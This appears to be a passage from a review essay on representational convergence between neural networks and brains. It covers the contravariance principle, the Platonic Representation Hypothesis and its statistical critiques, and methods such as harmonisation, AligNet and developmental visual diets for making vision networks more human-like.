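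The match between network layers and brain areas is not decisive evidence that the two process images in the same steps either. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly to predict human fMRI responses in V1 to V4. As the title indicates, networks can learn to do this without building their representations in the order of the brain's areas.

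### Language

The turning point near 70% accuracy is a result about object recognition, not language models. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models from 2023 to 2025 in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. Most of the studies that compared model sizes found that larger models predicted brain activity better. In one, by Antonello and colleagues, the prediction score rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size brought roughly the same gain.

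Larger models also give researchers more numbers to combine when they fit a mapping to the brain, so Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. The advantage of larger models then shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further improvement at predicting words did not improve the match.

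López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports a link between capability and similarity to the brain, although neither size nor skill at predicting words fully explains it. Lin's result casts doubt on the link with size. Language researchers also cannot check the trend against monkey neurons, as vision researchers did when they found the reversal.

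## Is there reason to expect capable systems to converge on the same solution?

Comparisons with brains cover only the networks and recordings that researchers happened to choose. A more general argument holds that if a task is hard enough, every system that solves it must work in much the same way. It has three premises:

1. The harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has.
2. When only a few solutions remain, they resemble one another.
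3. People and capable networks solve the same hard tasks.

If all three are true, a capable network should compute as people do, even if nobody designed it to.

### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, use the term "contravariance principle" for the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They define one task as harder than another if every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one. In their example, many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They therefore advise researchers to compare networks with brains on difficult, natural tasks.

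Cao and Yamins describe the principle as a tautology, since adding a requirement can only remove solutions. But the solutions that remain can still differ. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, both sort every list correctly but use very different procedures. Cao and Yamins argue that when two systems both succeed at a hard task, we should take seriously the possibility that they are alike in ways that matter for the task, though they do not claim that any task has only one solution. Fins, for example, evolved separately in several groups of animals and are physically similar in ways related to swimming.

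Their definition also helps explain why benchmarks leave room for shortcuts. A system that can detect pneumonia at any hospital will do well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but a network that only recognises the hospital will also do fairly well on them. The benchmark is therefore easier than the task its designers had in mind and has more solutions.

### From agreement between layers to matching units

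Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove theorems about when two networks that solve the same task must match. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear formula converts one layer's activity into the other's. The layers are strongly aligned if their units also correspond one to one, apart from differences in scale.

Weak alignment does not normally imply strong alignment. Suppose two units in network A have the values *x* and *y*, while two units in network B have the values *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Each pair can be calculated from the other with a linear formula, but no unit in A matches a unit in B. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the responses in A bend where *x* or *y* passes zero, while those in B bend where *x* + *y* or *x* − *y* passes zero. A linear formula cannot move a bend, so if both networks use these units, their next layers will not be weakly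 aligned. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU, the units they use must already match.

A unit leaves no such trace if its value never crosses zero or if later layers ignore it. The theorem therefore guarantees matches only for the units that the task requires:

share of matched units in a layer ≥ *m* ÷ *d*

Here *d* is the layer's width, or number of units, and *m* is the fewest units that a network of this design can use in that layer and still solve the task well enough. If a task requires 600 units in a layer of 800, at least 75% of the units have a match. If it requires only 40, the guarantee falls to 5%.

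Another theorem does not need to assume agreement in every layer. It applies to minimal networks, roughly those with no redundant units. If two minimal networks are weakly aligned at the end, their units must match in every earlier layer, except for extremely rare combinations of weights.

Real networks agree only approximately, and the error can grow with each layer back from the end. Suppose it can double at each layer, and the theorem guarantees that 96% of units match one layer from the end. If the layers are equally wide, the theorem guarantees a match for 84% of units two layers back, 36% three layers back and none four layers back. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated how fast the error grows in any real network.

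### Do the conditions hold for brains and large models?

Networks and brains do not yet show close linear agreement, since even the best networks leave about half of the variation in monkey neurons' responses unexplained. The theorem about minimal networks requires agreement only in their final outputs, but people and networks fail on different images, which suggests that their outputs do not agree closely either.

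Nobody knows how close large models or brains are to being minimal. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ratio *m*/*d* to be moderate or high in many trained networks, because language models keep getting better at predicting text as they get larger. This suggests that the extra units are useful, but it doesn't show how many units the task requires in any one layer. Removing units and retraining the network would give a better estimate. Yamins and Nayebi also speculate that evolution favoured minimal networks in brains because they save energy.

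The theorems also assume that the two systems have a similar design, with layers of weighted sums followed by a ReLU or a smoother version of it. Yamins and Nayebi extend them to transformers, though not to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Brains differ much more, and Cao and Yamins list differences in materials, energy use and development. They expect different constraints to produce different solutions. Even a small change in design can lead to a different solution, as with the "clock" and "pizza" methods of addition.

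Brains and networks also don't learn quite the same task. Cao and Yamins describe the tasks used to train vision networks as similar to those that brains evolved to perform, but somewhat artificial. They add that some features of the brain may be accidents of history. If several solutions were possible and evolution happened to reach one of them, there is no particular reason to expect a network to find the same one.

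Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard tasks. The theorems help explain why networks of one design become similar when they start from different random weights. Their conclusion about brains, however, depends on conditions that nobody has confirmed. The theorems also cover only the inputs in the task, so two networks that solve it could follow different rules on other inputs, as the 100 copies of BERT did.

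### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that networks trained on different tasks and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because images and text both reflect the same world. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

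Their main measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is how far two models agree about which items are close together. For a photograph of a dog and its caption, the researchers find the ten photographs that a vision model represents most like the dog photograph, and the ten captions that a language model represents most like its caption. If three of those captions belong to photographs in the first ten, the item scores 0.3. The researchers then average the scores over all the items.

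In one study of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, even though they had learned only from text. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, meaning that on average the two shared 16% of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 (10 ÷ 1,023) on the 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so the agreement was far above chance. Huh and colleagues, who ran the study, leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment.

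They suggest three causes of convergence:

- A network that has to do more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, which is the contravariance principle again.
- If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to come close to it.
- Networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

The preference for simplicity can also make networks converge on a shortcut, as in the experiment with stacked pictures of digits and vehicles. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for one purpose may use shortcuts, and they limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well.

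They also give a proof for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. In the ideal case, such a network represents the similarity of two events *a* and *b* as their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

log(*P*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)))

In a proof by Huh and colleagues, the similarity a network learns between two events depends on how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If each event occurs 10% of the time, they would occur together 1% of the time by chance. If they actually occur together 4% of the time, their similarity is log(0.04 ÷ 0.01), or about 1.4. This figure is the same whether a camera or a writer records the events, so a network trained on images and one trained on text learn the same similarities. The proof assumes that every observation preserves all the information about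 the event, which a short caption does not do. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that language and vision models were more similar when the captions were more detailed.

The alignment score depends on the training objective as well as on capability. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves convergence for certain training objectives and reports that predicting the next token achieves it inefficiently. A text model with 109 million parameters aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size did.

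### Does size inflate the scores?

Larger models can appear more similar for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. With a limited number of items, some measures give higher scores to wider layers even when the layers have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by chance.

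To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and took as a threshold the level that only about 5% of the scores exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold.

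Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near one another but not on the overall arrangement or the distances.

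You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore used a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, then calculates the share of links that two models have in common. After correction, this share also generally rose with capability. When they required the lengths of shared links to agree too, the trend weakened at both the local and global scales. They conclude that models agree on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are.

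Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this global measure mostly repeats the local one. The shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared.

Shi and colleagues also argue that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a real global trend. The threshold for the best score over all layers tends to follow the highest chance level of any layer, even if a different layer produced the best score. For example, the best-matching layer might score 0.30 in a small model and 0.40 in a large one, with a threshold of 0.05 for that layer in both. Corrected with that layer's own threshold, the score rises from 0.26 to 0.37. But if another layer has a threshold of 0.10 in the small model and 0.30 in the large one, and the correction uses those thresholds instead, the score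 falls from 0.22 to 0.14.

The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Parameters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

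When Shi and colleagues instead corrected the score at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families. Global convergence is therefore still an open question. The local trend is also somewhat uncertain. These results used Huh and colleagues' method of preparing the data, which limits extreme values. With a simpler method, the trends in the middle layer of BLOOMZ reversed for both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families also had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend.

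The result also depends on the number of items compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of image–caption pairs from 1,024 to a million and found a much weaker link between language models' capability and their nearest-neighbour overlap with vision models. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in overlap on larger sets to the test becoming stricter. Among a million photographs, the ten nearest to a picture of a dog may all show the same breed in the same pose, so overlap depends on much finer distinctions.

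*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't say whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until we specify which differences between representations to ignore. Convergence is almost trivial if any linear conversion is allowed and there are few items, but real models generally won't converge if all distances must match exactly.

### Convergence among networks and convergence on people

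Networks may become more similar to one another without becoming more similar to people. Huh and colleagues cite similarity to brains as further support for their hypothesis. López-Cardona and colleagues use it to predict that, if brains also approach the shared representation, larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that combine text with images will match brains better.

Networks do seem to approach a human representation of colour. Huh and colleagues found that language models arrange colours much as people perceive them. Counting which colours occur together in photographs gave roughly the same arrangement, so human descriptions aren't needed to produce it, although the models could have learned it from them.

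Other results show that convergence among networks differs from convergence with people. Networks' errors agreed more with other networks' errors than with people's, and no network that Höfling and colleagues studied matched the patterns across brain regions that people share. Networks may resemble one another because they have similar designs and training data. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, so AI systems could become human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

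*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a hypothesis that features found in many independently trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses. It also points out that networks could converge on a representation that people cannot interpret.

### Similar content and similar procedure

Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA compare how two networks arrange their inputs, but not how the networks produced that arrangement or what they do with it. Similarly, two people may agree about which towns are close together, although one learned this from a map and the other from years of driving, and they may still plan a journey in quite different ways.

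Even shared content is hard to establish from these scores. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give the example of an internal state that usually occurs when a system sees a dog but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and misrepresent the horse, or it might represent anything that looks like a dog. Correlations between inputs and activity are consistent with both interpretations, so Landau and Keren argue that researchers also need to know how later parts of the system use the state.

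*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides some evidence about feature use. For each word, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction in a layer's activity that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, then looked for a rotation that turns one model's directions into another's. This is a demanding test because a rotation must preserve lengths and angles. Between language models, a rotation fitted on some words and tested on others kept 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear conversion.

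The method also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model. When they added the result to the model's representation of a photograph of a dog, its answer changed from "dog" to "elephant", although they had not used either word to fit the rotation. Similar directions therefore have similar effects on the output of different models. However, the similarity between language models stopped rising with size at about a billion parameters.

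This is better evidence of shared function than a similarity score alone, but it covers only the path from an internal state to the output. One model could recognise elephants by their outline and another by their skin, and both could have a direction that leads to the word "elephant".

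## Can networks be trained to be more human-like without losing accuracy?

If capable systems must converge, networks should become more human-like as they become more accurate. Changing only how a network is trained tests this more directly than comparing published networks. If the network becomes much more human-like while its accuracy stays about the same, accuracy doesn't determine how human-like a network is. Training only on stylised images greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Four later methods have done better, at least on some measures.

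### Harmonisation

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, trained networks to rely on the parts of a photograph that people consider important. Their method, harmonisation, adds a penalty to the usual training loss when a network's attribution map differs from the map that ClickMe players made for the same photograph:

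loss = classification loss + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖*z*(*P*ᵢ(network's map))⁺ − *z*(*P*ᵢ(human map))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ *θ*²

*P*ᵢ is the map at one of several resolutions, so the penalty compares the two maps in outline as well as in detail. The function *z* rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The penalty therefore depends on where the most important regions are, not on how strongly the network responds overall. The last term penalizes large weights *θ*, and the λs set the strength of the two penalties.

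The researchers measured alignment by correlating human and network maps, then dividing the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. None of 84 ordinary networks scored above 38%. Harmonisation raised a vision transformer's alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by about 4%. EfficientNetB0 is a clearer test of whether alignment can change independently of accuracy, because its alignment rose sharply while its accuracy hardly changed.

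As a control, Fel and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and VGG16 with the same training recipe but without the map penalty. Both networks matched their published accuracy, so the recipe alone doesn't explain their gains. The researchers don't describe this control for the transformer, so some of its extra accuracy could have come from the recipe.

### Human similarity judgements

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used people's judgements of which things are alike. An ordinary network may represent a lizard and a plant similarly because they share colours and textures, while people group the lizard with other animals.

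The researchers started with 4.7 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. They fitted a linear transformation to the output of a large network, SigLIP, which raised its agreement with people's choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. Because people disagree with each other, the highest achievable agreement was 66.7%. The researchers then used the adjusted network as a "teacher" to pick the odd one out in 10 million sets of three ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce its choices and its confidence in them. They call the method AligNet.

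They tested the networks on new judgements from 473 people at three levels: telling apart broad categories, finding the boundary of a category, and making fine distinctions within one. The gains were largest for broad categories. The table shows how often three of the networks agreed with the majority of people on broad categories, where guessing would give 33%.

| Network | Original | Trained by the teacher without human data | Linear transformation only | AligNet |
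|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| SigLIP, a smaller version | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |

Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. AligNet networks can exceed that rate because they have learned something close to an average opinion, while each person has quirks. The gains were smaller on fine distinctions, where every network stayed below the human figure of 65.9%.

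Accuracy usually improved as well. When networks had to learn new classes from one labelled example each, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The control in the second column of results used the same teacher without the transformation fitted to human choices. In the paper's supplement, Muttenthaler and colleagues report that this control produced most of the improvement in learning from one example, and that the human data added a small but consistent amount. When they instead trained two networks directly on the human choices, accuracy on the one-example ImageNet test fell below its starting level in almost every setting. Human judgements can therefore be combined with high accuracy, but they are not the main reason for it here.

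### A developmental visual diet

Newborn babies see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained on images that imitated how sight improves from birth to the age of 25. Each pass through the training images represented one to four months of life. Early images were blurred and nearly grey, and a filter removed their weaker patterns to imitate poor sensitivity to contrast. All tests used clear images.

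The researchers chose three versions of the schedule on a small dataset, then applied them to a larger one of 1.5 million photographs. A normally trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 63.0% and a shape bias of 34%. The version chosen for accuracy reached 65.0%, with a shape bias of 70%. A balanced version had a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the version chosen for shape had a shape bias of 90%, within the human range. Shape bias could therefore double without any loss of accuracy, but raising it further reduced accuracy.

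When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages, so that the network saw the same kinds of image in a random order, it gave fewer shape answers. They also trained networks with only some of the three changes. Shape bias was 41% with blur alone, 44% with blur and reduced colour, and 73% with reduced contrast sensitivity alone, compared with 85% with all three. Earlier studies had concentrated on blur, which seems to matter less than contrast sensitivity. Each of these figures comes from a single trained network, so small differences between them mean little.

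### Eight categories instead of a thousand

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) changed the training labels without using human judgements or altering the images. They took an existing network, such as CLIP, found the directions along which its representations of ImageNet photographs varied most, and split the photographs at the median of each direction. One split gives two classes, two give four and three give eight. CLIP's first split roughly separates natural from manufactured things. They then trained new networks from random weights to predict these classes.

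Networks trained on eight classes had RSA scores as high as or higher than those of networks trained on the usual 1,000, both for higher visual areas in eight people and for inferior temporal cortex in two monkeys. They also did better on human similarity judgements than every other network tested, including much larger ones such as DINOv3. A version trained on 10,000 photographs beat a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

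The choice of categories mattered. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values were less similar to higher visual areas than an untrained network was. Training on eight hand-defined classes (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) matched 1,000-class training on similarity to the brain and beat it on agreement with human judgements, so the result does not depend on knowledge taken from CLIP.

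This experiment does not hold accuracy constant, because Mehta and Bonner measured each network's accuracy on its own task, and sorting photographs into eight groups is much easier than sorting them into 1,000. They acknowledge that recognising particular kinds of object would require further learning. The result shows that a network doesn't need to master fine distinctions to score highly on these measures, but it doesn't show that the network could learn those distinctions later and keep its high scores.

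RSA may also favour networks trained on coarse classes. People's similarity judgements fall into broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, and a network trained to separate broad groups will produce a similar table of distances, whichever features it uses. When Mehta and Bonner instead fitted a linear mapping to the human brain recordings, the coarsely trained networks matched the network trained on 1,000 classes but did not outperform it, and they needed 32 classes to match it.

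### Do the gains carry over to other measures?

A network trained to score well on one measure of human-likeness may have learned little beyond that measure. Harmonised networks also agreed better with maps from Clicktionary, a similar game between two people, but this is nearly the same test. Fel and colleagues therefore asked 199 people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether a picture contained an animal when only some of the parts that Clicktionary had identified as most important were visible. As more of the picture appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's, although its training had not included this task. However, the transformer had an advantage because it had been trained to rely on such parts.

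Brain recordings are a more independent test. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonised networks predicted neural activity in monkey inferior temporal cortex significantly better, and that the networks' sensitivity to adversarial changes was more like people's.

Some measures of similarity to people barely changed. AligNet shifted networks' scores by less than two percentage points on a test of predicting which of two distorted image patches people would find closer to an original, although this test used early layers, which AligNet changes least. In the coarse-category study, training of any kind made little difference to the networks' similarity to early visual areas.

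Lu and colleagues show most clearly why one measure is not enough. They tested networks on scenes whose elements form a hidden shape, such as a teapot. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the images, and one trained on stylised images, which has a high shape bias, did so in only 14.3%. The developmental version chosen for shape bias reached 36.2%, more than any other network tested, but the version chosen for accuracy reached only 16.4%. That second version had doubled its shape bias without losing accuracy, yet it gained much less of the ability that shape bias is supposed to indicate.

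### Does the procedure change, or only the score?

In the AligNet study, researchers also fitted a linear transformation of a network's final representation while keeping all of the network's weights fixed, so every layer processed the image exactly as before. The smaller SigLIP's agreement with people on broad categories still rose from 46.9% to 68.2%, almost as high as after full AligNet training. Human-like similarity judgements can therefore come from rearranging a network's final representation, without changing how the network computes it. ViT-B gained only five points this way, so its larger gain under AligNet required changes inside the network. These changes were larger towards the last layers.

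Harmonisation changes the network's weights, but Fel and colleagues distinguish where an observer finds important features from how it uses them. Their penalty applies only to the location, so a harmonised network could rely on a dog's face, as people do, but use the fur's texture instead of the face's outline. The animal test is some evidence that the use of features changed too, but it does not show the steps in the network's computation.

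The developmental diet probably changed the network's features, since the network chosen for shape could recognise hidden shapes that ordinary networks mostly missed. But it might still combine the parts of a teapot differently from people. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to change the network's internal activity and compare the effects with what is known about human vision, which is much harder than improving a score.

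### When is human-likeness worth having?

Scientists who want a model of human vision value likeness for its own sake, but engineers need it to bring some other benefit, and the usual candidate is robustness. On heavily distorted images, the balanced developmental network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one for noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate for faults such as heavy compression. Some of this advantage may come from practice, because its training included many blurred and low-contrast images. AligNet also helped networks trained on some members of a category, such as certain breeds of dog, to recognise others. Even the teacher network improved on this test when the researchers trained it on its own transformed judgements, which suggests that the human data contributed something.

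Training networks to be more human-like could also make it easier for users to anticipate when they might be wrong. Before AligNet training, networks' uncertainty about broad categories was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer. Afterwards, the correlation was about 0.5. However, this result concerns similarity judgements and may not extend to mistakes in naming objects.

Making the same errors as people is a disadvantage when a network is meant to catch their mistakes. Suppose a radiologist and a network each miss 10% of tumours. If their errors are unrelated, they both miss 1% of tumours. If they fail on exactly the same scans, they both miss 10%, and the network adds nothing. Linsley and colleagues suggest that strategies unlike those of people may be very valuable in biomedical image analysis, and Muttenthaler and colleagues note that copying people perfectly would include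 copying their flaws. But a network that recognises the hospital instead of the disease also uses a strategy unlike a radiologist's, so an unfamiliar strategy is worth keeping only if it still works on patients from new hospitals.
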